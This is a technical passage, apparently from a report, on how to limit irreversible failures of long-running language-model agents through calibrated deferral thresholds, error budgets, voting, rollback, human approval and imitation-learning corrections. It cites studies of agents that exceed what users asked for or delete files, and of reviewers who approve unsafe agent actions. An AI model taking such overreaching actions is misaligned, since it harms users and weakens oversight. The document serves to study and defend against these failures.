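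With exactly 99,999 cases, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single bad case can make it too high. If labelers get 0.1% of the decisions wrong, about 100 cases have the wrong answer. A good model gives those answers almost no probability, so their scores are close to 1. The threshold then admits nearly every action, and the agent defers nearly every decision. The developer needs 499,999 cases to leave four scores above the threshold.

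Even if the cases are independent, a calibration set of the minimum size also has a 37% chance of producing a threshold whose true step error rate is above 0.001%. To be 99% confident that the threshold meets the limit, the developer needs about 460,000 independent cases. The 1,000-step agent makes that many decisions in 460 episodes, but decisions from the same episode are not independent, so they don't count as 460,000 separate cases.

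### Unequal shares

The union bound is 1% however the budget is divided, so the developer can choose the division that causes the least deferral. Li proves that equal shares give the best bound under the stronger guarantee, which is conditional on earlier success, but the difference is tiny. If one step received half the budget and the other 999 shared the rest, the bound would rise from 0.995% to 0.996%.

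The steps that can do damage are the obvious candidates for larger shares. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 actions can change anything permanently, and that the developer gives the agent read-only access for the other 980. Each of the 20 can then have a share of 0.05%, and the minimum calibration set shrinks from 99,999 cases to 1,999. This works only if the read-only restriction ensures that the other 980 actions, which have a share of zero, cannot cause the failure.

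Engineers who plan routes for vehicles have a systematic way of choosing the shares. They call a limit on the probability of failure a chance constraint. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) call the choice of shares risk allocation and illustrate it with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall during the whole race below 0.1%. A wide safety margin adds little time on a straight but a lot at a corner, so the driver should accept most of the risk at the corners.

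Their algorithm starts from equal shares and repeats three operations:

1. It plans the best route that respects every step's current share.
2. At each step where the planned route stays clear of its safety margin, the real risk is below the share, so the algorithm lowers the share towards the real risk.
3. It divides the freed risk among the steps where the route touches the margin, which lets the next route run closer to the obstacle there.

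Risk allocation never makes the route worse from one round to the next, and the shares of risk always add up to the budget. Ono and Williams simulated an underwater vehicle that maps the seabed and should fly as low as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom over 20 steps. An older method that spreads the risk evenly and uses a very cautious bound kept the vehicle 99.3 metres above the seabed on average, with an actual failure rate below 0.001%. Risk allocation lowered the average to 55.2 metres, with a failure rate of 3.7%. A method that estimates the risk from random samples reached 51.1 metres but exceeded the 5% limit, with a failure rate of 8.5%.

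The algorithm doesn't always find the best allocation. For linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, Ono and Williams prove in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that choosing the shares is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also the best overall. On 237 random problems, their algorithm did slightly better on average than a standard method that is guaranteed to converge eventually, and took a third of a second instead of about 26 seconds. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), which used a different kind of controller and a 3% risk budget, equal shares left the real risk far below 3%, while iterative allocation brought it close to 3%.

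An agent's developer can borrow the idea but lacks the information that makes it work so well. The vehicle's planner has a known probability distribution for the disturbances, so it can calculate the risk at every step. The developer of a language-model agent has only calibration data, and must choose the shares using different data from the data used to set the thresholds. Otherwise the shares would fit the calibration cases better than new ones, and the two would no longer be exchangeable.

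### Budgets for an unknown horizon

An equal division requires the developer to know the largest possible number of steps. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) discusses the same problem in clinical trials that test hypotheses one after another without a known total. The standard solution, alpha-spending, gives each test a share of the budget from an infinite series that adds up to the whole budget. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that alpha-spending, like the Bonferroni correction, works under any dependence between the tests.

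The squares give a simple series. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares

$$\alpha_t = 0.01 \cdot \frac{6}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

add up to exactly 1% however long the episode lasts. But the first step takes 61% of the budget and the first ten take 94%. From step 25 on, every step gets less than the 0.001% it would have had under an equal division over 1,000 steps.

Shares proportional to $1/t^{1.1}$ shrink more slowly, so late steps get more of the error budget. The table gives each step's share and the minimum number of calibration cases it requires.

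| Step | Share, 1/t² series | Cases needed | Share, 1/t^1.1 series | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61% | 164 | 0.094% | 1,058 |
| 10 | 0.0061% | 16,449 | 0.0075% | about 13,300 |
| 100 | 0.000061% | 1.6 million | 0.00060% | about 168,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000061% | 164 million | 0.000047% | 2.1 million |

Even in the slower series, step 1,000 gets about one twentieth of an equal share, because the series reserves 47% of the budget for steps after the thousandth, which the agent in the example never takes. Any series that adds up to a finite total must shrink towards zero. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls the result "alpha-death", the point after which a statistician can hardly detect anything. Tian and Ramdas, in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019), prove for a model with normally distributed data that the expected number of real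 effects found stays finite even if the testing never stops. If an agent's confidence scores behaved like those tests, the agent would act on its own a limited number of times and then defer almost everything.

A developer can usually avoid this by imposing a maximum length. If the agent must stop after 2,000 steps and hand over to a person, dividing the budget equally gives each step 0.0005%, which requires 199,999 calibration cases. That is twice as many as a known horizon of 1,000 steps requires, but about a tenth of what the slower series requires at step 1,000.

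The agent could also allocate its error budget as it goes, using a share only when it meets a dangerous step. Knowing each step's average error rate is then not enough to prove the guarantee. Suppose database commands fail 0.05% of the time on average but far more often when the agent has misread the task. If the agent also issues more database commands in those episodes, it uses more shares where they understate the risk. The total risk stays within 1% if each step's error rate, given everything that happened earlier in the episode, is at most the share used on it, and if the shares add up to at most 1% in every episode. Ordinary calibration doesn't establish the first condition because it limits only the average error rate.

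*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a running budget of this kind for language-model agents. Before each step, the system estimates the step's tail risk, meaning the harm from its worst outcomes, and compares it with the remaining budget. If the estimate is too high, the system rejects the action, returns to the previous state and tries another. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the system allows it and then ends the run. Because the risks are estimated empirically, the check can reduce harm but can't guarantee a limit on the total.

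### Different budgets for different turns

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) introduced MiCP, which divides a conformal error budget unequally among the turns of a language model. It is for systems that answer a question over several turns and search for more documents at each one. At every turn, the model produces 15 answers, and MiCP groups those with the same meaning. If the answers agree closely enough, MiCP stops and returns the most frequent ones. If it reaches the last turn without stopping, it adds "Can't Answer" to the answers it returns.

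The turn budgets limit one particular error. For some questions, the right answer never appears among the model's samples, and the set is then correct only if it includes "Can't Answer". If MiCP stops early on such a question, it loses that option. Each turn t therefore has its own share $\alpha_t$ and its own stopping threshold, subject to

$$\sum_t (1-c_t)\,\alpha_t \le (1-c)\,\alpha ,$$

where $c_t$ is the proportion of remaining questions that the model can answer at turn t, and c is the proportion it can answer at any turn. The weights take account of how many unanswerable questions each turn faces. Suppose α is 10%, c is 60% and the three values of $c_t$ are 40%, 50% and 60%. Equal shares would be 2.7% each. If the first turn gets 5% instead, the second can have 2% and the last gets nothing.

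Zhou and colleagues chose the shares by trying many combinations on 300 questions, set the thresholds on another 300 and tested on 300 more. The answer sets met the target rate in nearly all tests, with target error rates from 5% to 25%. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, MiCP used an average of 1.8 turns instead of three on a dataset of questions built from templates, and 2.5 to 2.7 turns on the others. With GPT-4o-mini on one dataset, it did not reduce the number of turns. Choosing the shares only to minimise turns put more of the budget on early turns and gave the shortest runs.

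These experiments had at most three turns, far fewer than the steps of a 1,000-step agent, and an error meant a bad answer set, not a harmful action. The search over shares wouldn't scale either. Zhou and colleagues tried 20 values for each share they could vary, and ten such shares would give about ten trillion combinations. The developer of a long-running agent would have to sort its steps into a few kinds and give every step of a kind the same share.

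### When errors overlap

The union bound counts an episode twice if two of its steps fail. For two steps with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the exact episode failure rate is $p_1 + p_2 - q$, where $q$ is the probability that both fail. If each step fails 5% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.30, then $q$ is 1.7% and the episode failure rate is 8.3%, while the union bound is 10%. A developer who can prove a lower bound on $q$ can subtract it from the union bound, and may then relax the thresholds and defer less often.

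Li measured how much this helps on a pipeline for detecting network intrusions. In the first stage, a language model sorts a network traffic record into one of five categories, such as normal traffic, denial-of-service attack or probe. In the second, the same model picks one of four variants of the attack. Li fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave each stage half of a 10% error budget. The tests used two public datasets, CIC-IDS-2018 and RT-IoT2022. Li calibrated on 500 records from the first and 150 from the second, and repeated this with five random splits.

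Both prediction sets contained the right label for 92.7% of records on average over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, above the 90% target. One combination reached only 89.4%. That doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets and test records, and Li averaged over only five calibration sets.

The 7.3% of failures were less dangerous than they sound. Almost every prediction set contained one label or none, so a failure nearly always meant an empty set, which an agent can detect and respond to by deferring. The experiment therefore gives little information about how often the agent would have acted wrongly. It also left out normal traffic, because Li tested the two stages together only on denial-of-service attacks in the first dataset and probes in the second.

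The operator then has to prove that the failure rate is below the union bound's 10%. If the operator can see the results of both stages on the same records, the best method is a joint audit, which counts the records where either stage failed and computes an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. With 3,500 audited records from CIC-IDS-2018 and 1,376 from RT-IoT2022, the limit averaged 8.6%, which is 13.7% tighter than the union bound. With only 397 and 109 records, it averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the union bound, and the union bound needs no audit. Even with the larger audit, the limit was below 10% in only seven of the 12 combinations.

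An operator who buys the stages from different suppliers may have only separately certified limits: an upper limit on each stage's error rate and a lower limit on the overlap. In Li's larger audit, the two upper limits added up to 10.6% on average and the overlap was at least 0.7%. The resulting bound was 9.9%, which is 0.6 percentage points below the union bound (calculated from unrounded figures). Each of the three limits has its own margin for sampling error, and these margins add up.

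Overlap explains only part of the 13.7%. On RT-IoT2022, each stage failed on about 3.4% of records instead of the 5% its budget allowed, which alone lowers the sum from 10% to 6.8%. Overlap then lowered the real failure rate to 4.8%. On CIC-IDS-2018, the two stages' errors were almost uncorrelated, and overlap removed only about 0.3 percentage points. Also, the 10% guarantee is marginal, whereas the audit concerns the thresholds actually in use.

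Li also found that a badly designed test can itself make the stages' errors overlap. In an earlier version of the pipeline, the second label only renamed the first, so the stages failed on the same records and their errors had an average correlation of 0.78. With a separate second task, the average fell to 0.30. The remaining correlation came from records that are hard for any model. On RT-IoT2022, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or two different models did, and it disappeared when Li shuffled the records between stages.

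The guarantee failed when Li applied the first stage to the other dataset's traffic without changing the model or the threshold. In all 12 tests, the prediction set contained the right label for none of 2,000 records. Two of the models still ranked the right category first for 77 to 78% of records, but they were less confident than on familiar traffic and never reached the calibrated threshold. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, and any others contained only wrong labels. An agent that defers on empty sets would therefore have sent nearly every record to an analyst. Li couldn't test the second stage in this way because the two datasets have different attack variants.

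### Three or more stages

For chains of three or more steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair of steps from the union bound can give a figure far below the real risk. Suppose three steps always fail together, with probability p. The error rates sum to 3p and the three overlaps also sum to 3p, so the difference is zero, although the episode fails with probability p.

No formula based only on pairs of steps can give the exact risk. Li proves this with two chains of three steps that have different risks. In both chains, each step fails half the time and each pair of steps fails together 27% of the time, so every pairwise correlation is identical.

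| Number of failed steps | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |
| Episode failure rate | 73% | 96% |

In the first chain, failures mostly come in twos, so fewer episodes contain one. Independent errors would give a rate of 87.5%, between the rates of the two chains. An operator who measured every pair of steps perfectly still couldn't tell which chain was running.

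A valid upper bound subtracts fewer overlaps. A spanning tree is a set of lines that connects all the steps without forming a loop, and for K steps it has K − 1 lines. The spanning-tree bound is the sum of the step error rates minus the overlaps along those lines. It holds because we can start at any step and follow the lines outwards, and each new step adds at most the episodes where it fails and the step it is linked to does not. In the three-step example, the bound is 150% − 2 × 27% = 96%, which is exactly the risk of the second chain. The operator can choose the tree with the largest total proven overlap.

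Li tested only two-stage pipelines, which have just one pair of stages. The results for three or more stages are mathematical, and Li did not test them on a real pipeline or estimate what they would save there. Li extrapolated the one figure for three stages from the two-stage correlations.

The 1,000-step agent would gain almost nothing from these methods. To have a 95% chance of proving that two steps' failures overlap, an auditor needs about 3/q cases, where q is how often the two steps fail together, and Li shows that no valid method can do much better. Under an equal division, q is at most 0.001%, so the proof would take about 300,000 audited episodes for a single pair. An operator with that many audited episodes could count the failed ones instead. Just 299 independent episodes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the episode failure rate is below 1%.

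## Meeting a very small step error rate

Dividing the error budget equally among steps allows the 1,000-step agent one error per 100,000 decisions. If the underlying model errs at 1% of steps, its error rate is 1,000 times too high. A developer can lower the rate by sampling the model several times and taking a vote, undoing errors after they happen, or handing decisions to a person.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

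Suppose the agent's software asks the model for the next action in repeated fresh calls, counts each answer as a vote, and executes an action only once it has k more votes than any other. Let p be the probability that a single vote is right. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same action.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right action k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong action wins the swapped sequence, whose probability is $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. Whatever w is, the swapped sequence is r times as likely as the original, where

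$$r = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k .$$

Every win for the right action has a mirror image of this kind, so the wrong action is r times as likely to win as the right one. Since one of them eventually wins, the wrong action wins with probability r/(1+r). With p = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Required lead k | Average votes per step | Step error rate | Clean episodes, 1,000 steps | Clean episodes, 1,000,000 steps |
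|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.01% | 90.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

With a lead of three, the 1,000-step agent would use a tenth of its error budget and make about three model calls per step. Increasing the lead by one vote divides the error rate by about 99, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the horizon. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent.

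### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini for each vote on each move, required a lead of three votes, and made every move correctly.

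Each call gave the model the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went into the prompt for the following move. MAKER also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because such answers were more often wrong.

The run needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating the cost of the whole task from each candidate's price and error rate. Using more expensive reasoning models would have raised the total cost even if they had never made an error. The cost would also have risen exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two votes would then agree only if every move matched.

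Several features of the puzzle made it suitable for voting. The strategy leaves exactly one right move in every position, so the software can compare answers character by character. Everything the model needs to know fits in a few lines of text. The developers could also calculate the right answer to any step, so they could measure the error rate on a random sample before paying for the full run. An agent that administers a server has none of these advantages. It can write the same command in many ways, several different commands may be acceptable, and the right choice may depend on something it read 400 steps earlier. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that judge would make errors too.

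### When samples share their errors

Two calls to the same model with the same prompt can both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is a trap, where the model picks the same wrong action 90% of the time, and that it errs at 0.91% of the other steps. The average error rate is still 1%. But at a trap, a vote that requires a lead of four picks the wrong action more than 99.9% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes that error even more likely. The step error rate after voting stays at about 0.1%, and 63% of 1,000-step episodes fail. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a similar statistical model, in which a hidden variable occasionally pushes many agents towards the same wrong answer.

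To stay within its budget by voting, the agent must therefore meet a trap at fewer than one step in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent test steps without a wrong vote. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues compared two sets of answers to 10,000 random steps and found no step where both were wrong. This is encouraging but shows only that double errors occur at fewer than about 0.03% of steps, so a million steps could still contain about 300 of them.

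The full run contained more double errors than independence predicts. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding such answers reduced it. One step needed 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers to that step. In both, the model mistook the bottom disk on the same peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The answers counted as different candidates only because they recorded the resulting position differently.

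Other voting schemes often rely on the assumption that shared errors are rare. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) bases its reliability figures on calls making errors independently, which it justifies by the use of different random seeds and sampling temperatures. Measurements on harder questions contradict this assumption. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from each of eight open models and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For the two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, the rate was 74 to 77% on two multiple-choice benchmarks. If wrong answers were spread evenly, it would be 33% on the four-option benchmark and 11% on the ten-option one. On competition mathematics, where the answer can be any number, the rate was between 10% and 59%, depending on the model, the test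 and whether reasoning was on.

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, but also less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. These benchmarks are far harder than most of an agent's steps, so the 14% is not an estimate of how often an agent meets such problems. The results do show that voting can't fix a problem that the model usually gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where voting lowered the expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for one small model and 66% for another.

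Using different models helps only to a limited extent because their errors are often correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

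A developer might instead let the agent defer whenever the votes disagree. This would have caught the step that took 18 votes, but it can't catch an error that every sample agrees on. Althoubi cites work by Tan and colleagues in which a measure of disagreement did slightly worse than chance at identifying such errors.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the agent can change, such as its files and databases. If the agent makes a mistake, the software restores the copy and lets the agent try again.

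The 1,000-step agent's guarantee covers only irreversible failures, so rollback helps only if it makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible. For example, the software could copy every database table before the agent deletes it and store the copy where the agent can't reach it. Rollback can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

The software also has to determine how far back to go. If the agent chose the wrong table at step 200 and the task failed at step 900, restoring the state at step 850 won't help. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to find the decisive error, which it defines as the earliest error from which the system can't recover. The method starts with failed runs in which someone has marked that error. A language model scores every step by how likely it is to be the decisive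 error.

1. For each calibration run, add up the scores from the decisive error to the end of the run and divide by the number of steps.
2. Sort these totals and take the threshold at the usual conformal position.
3. In a new failed run, start from the last step and add earlier steps one by one, for as long as the total stays at or below the threshold.
4. Restore the state at the earliest step included and restart the agent with a record of the failed attempt.

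If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs and contains a single decisive error, the included steps contain that error with the chosen probability, 80% in the main experiments. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the second attempt succeeds.

Feng and colleagues tested rollback on failed attempts at school mathematics problems. The attempts averaged 8.5 steps and were split into three groups of 100, with the decisive error mostly early in the first group, in the middle in the second and late in the third. After a rollback with the conformal method, agents solved 77%, 68% and 75% of the problems. Restarting at the single step most likely to contain the decisive error solved 76%, 67% and 71%, so the conformal method's advantage is within the margin of error. They produced the failures by instructing an agent to make a mistake at a chosen step, and agents may avoid such mistakes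 more easily on a second try than they avoid their own.

The method was much less precise on real failures. On 184 runs with errors marked by people, it included 88% of a run's steps on average, so a rollback would have repeated nearly all the work. A variant that starts from the beginning of the run left out more steps, but it always includes the first step, so a rollback to that step would mean starting over.

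Recovering three in four failed runs would also leave the 1,000-step agent far from its 1% target. If 63% of its episodes fail and every failure is reversible, 16% would still fail after one rollback. Reaching the target would require recovering more than 98% of the failures. The operator must also notice each failure before undoing it, whereas Feng and colleagues started with runs they knew had failed.

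### Handing decisions to a person

Suppose the agent defers 2% of its 1,000 steps, and the mentor gives a harmful answer once in 1,000. The mentor then answers 20 times per episode, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%. That is twice the 1% target, even if the agent makes no errors on the other 980 steps. To account for only half of the 1% target, the mentor would need an error rate of one in 4,000. Deferring more steps increases this risk, and if the agent deferred all 1,000, 63% of episodes would fail.

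A mentor who only approves or refuses the agent's proposals causes harm only by approving a harmful one. The risk per deferral is therefore the share of proposals that are harmful times the probability that the mentor approves a harmful proposal. That probability was high in two experiments from 2026.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. A display that summarised the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one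 lowered it to 24%, but this last drop could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the two fullest displays, so an episode with 20 deferrals would take roughly 5 to 13 minutes of a person's time. The volunteers also refused 8 to 14% of the legitimate requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action let through 40% of those seven. Others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they let through 60%, mostly by approving the actions when the agent asked. Some participants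 may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested, so these figures probably overstate the rate of real mistakes.

Both experiments were short, and people who review agents all day may stop reviewing altogether. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

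Deferral can still bring the agent within its target if harmful proposals are already rare. Suppose again that only 20 of the 1,000 steps can do permanent damage, that the agent defers all 20, and that one proposal in 1,000 is harmful. If the mentor approves 24% of harmful proposals, the episode failure rate is at most 20 × 0.001 × 0.24, or about 0.5%. At the 55% measured with the conventional prompt, the bound is 1.1%, just over the target. However, this mentor would see one harmful proposal in every 50 episodes, among about 1,000 harmless ones. Half the requests shown to the volunteers who approved 24% to 55% of unsafe requests were unsafe, and a person who almost never sees a harmful request will probably miss a larger share of them.

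## How an agent's own actions invalidate its calibration

The union bound turns step error rates into a limit on the episode failure rate, but only if those rates hold for the steps the agent will take. A developer measures them on past steps, in states produced by a person or an earlier version of the agent. When the developer installs a new threshold, the agent acts where it used to defer and may reach states that are rare or missing in the old data. This is called policy-induced shift, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state.

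### Dependence and shift

Policy-induced shift is easy to confuse with the dependence between steps of the same episode. A thousand steps from one episode carry less information than a thousand steps from separate episodes, because misreading the task affects every step in that episode. A developer can remove this dependence by drawing one random step from each of many episodes, or by treating each complete episode as one calibration case.

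Neither remedy helps if the new agent's episodes come from a different distribution than the old agent's. Suppose a developer draws one random step from each of 1,000 episodes run with the old threshold, and one from each of 1,000 run with the new threshold. All 2,000 steps are independent, but the error rate on the old steps can still be a bad estimate of the error rate on the new ones.

For example, suppose an agent makes two decisions per episode on a server, first freeing some disk space and then deleting duplicate files. The developer logs many episodes with a strict confidence threshold of 0.95. At the first decision the agent's confidence is always 0.90, so it defers, and the mentor frees the space with a standard tool. At the second its confidence is always 0.97, so it acts, and in 0.5% of episodes it deletes the only copy of a file. The log also contains the action the agent would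 have taken at the first decision, which never does any damage.

The developer wants at most 1% of decisions to cause harm. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent would have made both decisions itself, and its error rate on the log is 0.25%, so the calibration accepts 0.85. But the agent frees disk space in its own way, and in one episode out of five it leaves the files in an arrangement that the mentor's tool never produces. In that state, the agent is still 97% confident, but it deletes the only copy of a file 30% of the time.

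| | Log, threshold 0.95 | In use, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who frees the disk space | Mentor | Agent |
| Episodes that reach the unusual arrangement | 0% | 20% |
| Harmful actions at the second decision | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmful actions per decision | 0.25% | 3.2% |

A larger log wouldn't have helped, because the unusual arrangement never occurs under the old threshold. Recalibrating on the new episodes also fails, because it makes the agent too cautious. In the new log, a threshold of 0.95 appears to cause harm at 3.2% of decisions, because the agent would still have acted at every second decision. The developer would conclude that the agent must defer everything, although a threshold of 0.95 was safe. Once the agent defers everything, its log looks safe again, and a threshold of 0.85 passes calibration again.

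### One mistake leads to unfamiliar states

The classic analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the imitator's total loss can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps in the episode.

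Let ε be the imitator's average error rate per step in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, $\pi^*$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the imitator's, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

The proof starts from the imitator's first mistake. Until then, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert would have reached. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is therefore at most the imitator's error rate at step t on the expert's states. In the worst case, the mistake leads to a cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Summing over the T steps gives an expected extra cost of at most T × Tε.

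The quadratic growth can happen. Suppose a model produces a sequence of yes-or-no outputs, and the right value of each depends on the one before. One slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula for the expected number of mistakes in such a problem. With ε at 0.01% and 1,000 steps, the formula gives 47 mistakes. The expected number would be 0.1 if the model received the correct previous output at each step, as it does in training.

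These 47 mistakes are an average over all sequences, but only 9.5% of sequences contain any mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake grows only linearly with the horizon, because the imitator stays in familiar states until its first mistake. The union bound therefore holds for the imitator even if the developer measured its error rates only on the expert's states, provided that every departure from the expert counts as a mistake.

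That condition is too strict for most agents. In the server example, the agent departs from the mentor's method in every episode, and the departure itself is harmless. The union bound on departures is 100%, which is useless. The bound on harmful departures doesn't hold because it leaves out what happens after a harmless one.

### Collecting corrections where the agent goes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which trains the imitator on the states that the imitator itself visits.

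1. Record some episodes of the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy, and ask the expert what they would have done in every state it reaches. The expert may take over some of the actions in early rounds, when the policy is still poor.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

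The benefit depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the imitator acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the episode. Giving the imitator one more step adds at most u times the chance that it errs there. Over all T steps, the imitator's total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the imitator's own states.

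If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. If nobody can recover, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The guarantee in the running example only concerns whether an episode contains an irreversible failure, so an episode's loss is at most 1 and u is 1. This gives the union bound again, but with error rates for the agent's own steps.

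Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger used about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. The policy from an earlier method, which mixes several policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed what to do right next to one. In handwriting recognition, where the model's own output affects only one input, the previous letter, DAgger raised accuracy per character only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

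A developer could calibrate in the same way, by running the agent with its new threshold, having the mentor judge its decisions, and adding the results to the calibration set. But the flawed agent has to run to produce the data. The game put a fallen kart back on the track, but a company can't recover its only backup once an agent deletes it, so the developer would need to run the agent on a realistic copy of the server. DAgger's guarantee for limited data also requires on the order of T² episodes, which is a million for 1,000 steps before any constant factors. Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to lower this to roughly T.

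### What later theory changed

More recent theory has shown that the quadratic growth partly comes from counting errors per step. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner chooses among M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner sees n complete episodes and keeps a candidate that matches the expert at every step of all of them. A candidate that departs from the expert in a share ρ of episodes passes this test with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate therefore departs from the expert in at most

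$$\rho = \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

of episodes. The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. With a million candidates and δ at 1%, about 1,850 demonstrations limit departures to 1% of episodes, whether an episode has ten steps or 1,000. The extra cost is at most ρT if every step can cost 1, and at most ρ if the total cost of an episode can't exceed 1. In experiments on Atari games and one other environment, the cloned policy's loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon.

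The Ross and Bagnell bound remains correct. It starts from a step error rate ε, which allows departures in up to Tε of all episodes. Complete demonstrations let the learner control ρ directly. However, if the learner may use a different rule at each step, the number of candidates M grows exponentially with T, so ln M grows linearly with T and the result depends on the horizon again.

The argument also assumes that at least one candidate can do what the expert does. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't. Such learners do better if they also practise from states that good policies within their ability would reach. An agent built on a language model is probably in this position. A mentor may know things about a server that the model has no way of finding out, so no amount of training on the mentor's choices would make the agent match the mentor.

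### Reweighting old cases

A developer who can't run the new agent may be able to correct the old data with importance weighting. This method weights each logged case by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, so an action that was rare under the old policy and is common under the new one counts for more.

Suppose the old agent in the server example had ignored its threshold in a random 5% of episodes and freed the disk space itself, as the new agent always does. Those episodes get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and all others get a weight of zero. The weighted harm at the second decision averages 6.4%, which is the new agent's true rate, but only 500 of the 10,000 episodes contribute to the estimate. If the old agent had never freed the space itself, computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and no correction would be possible.

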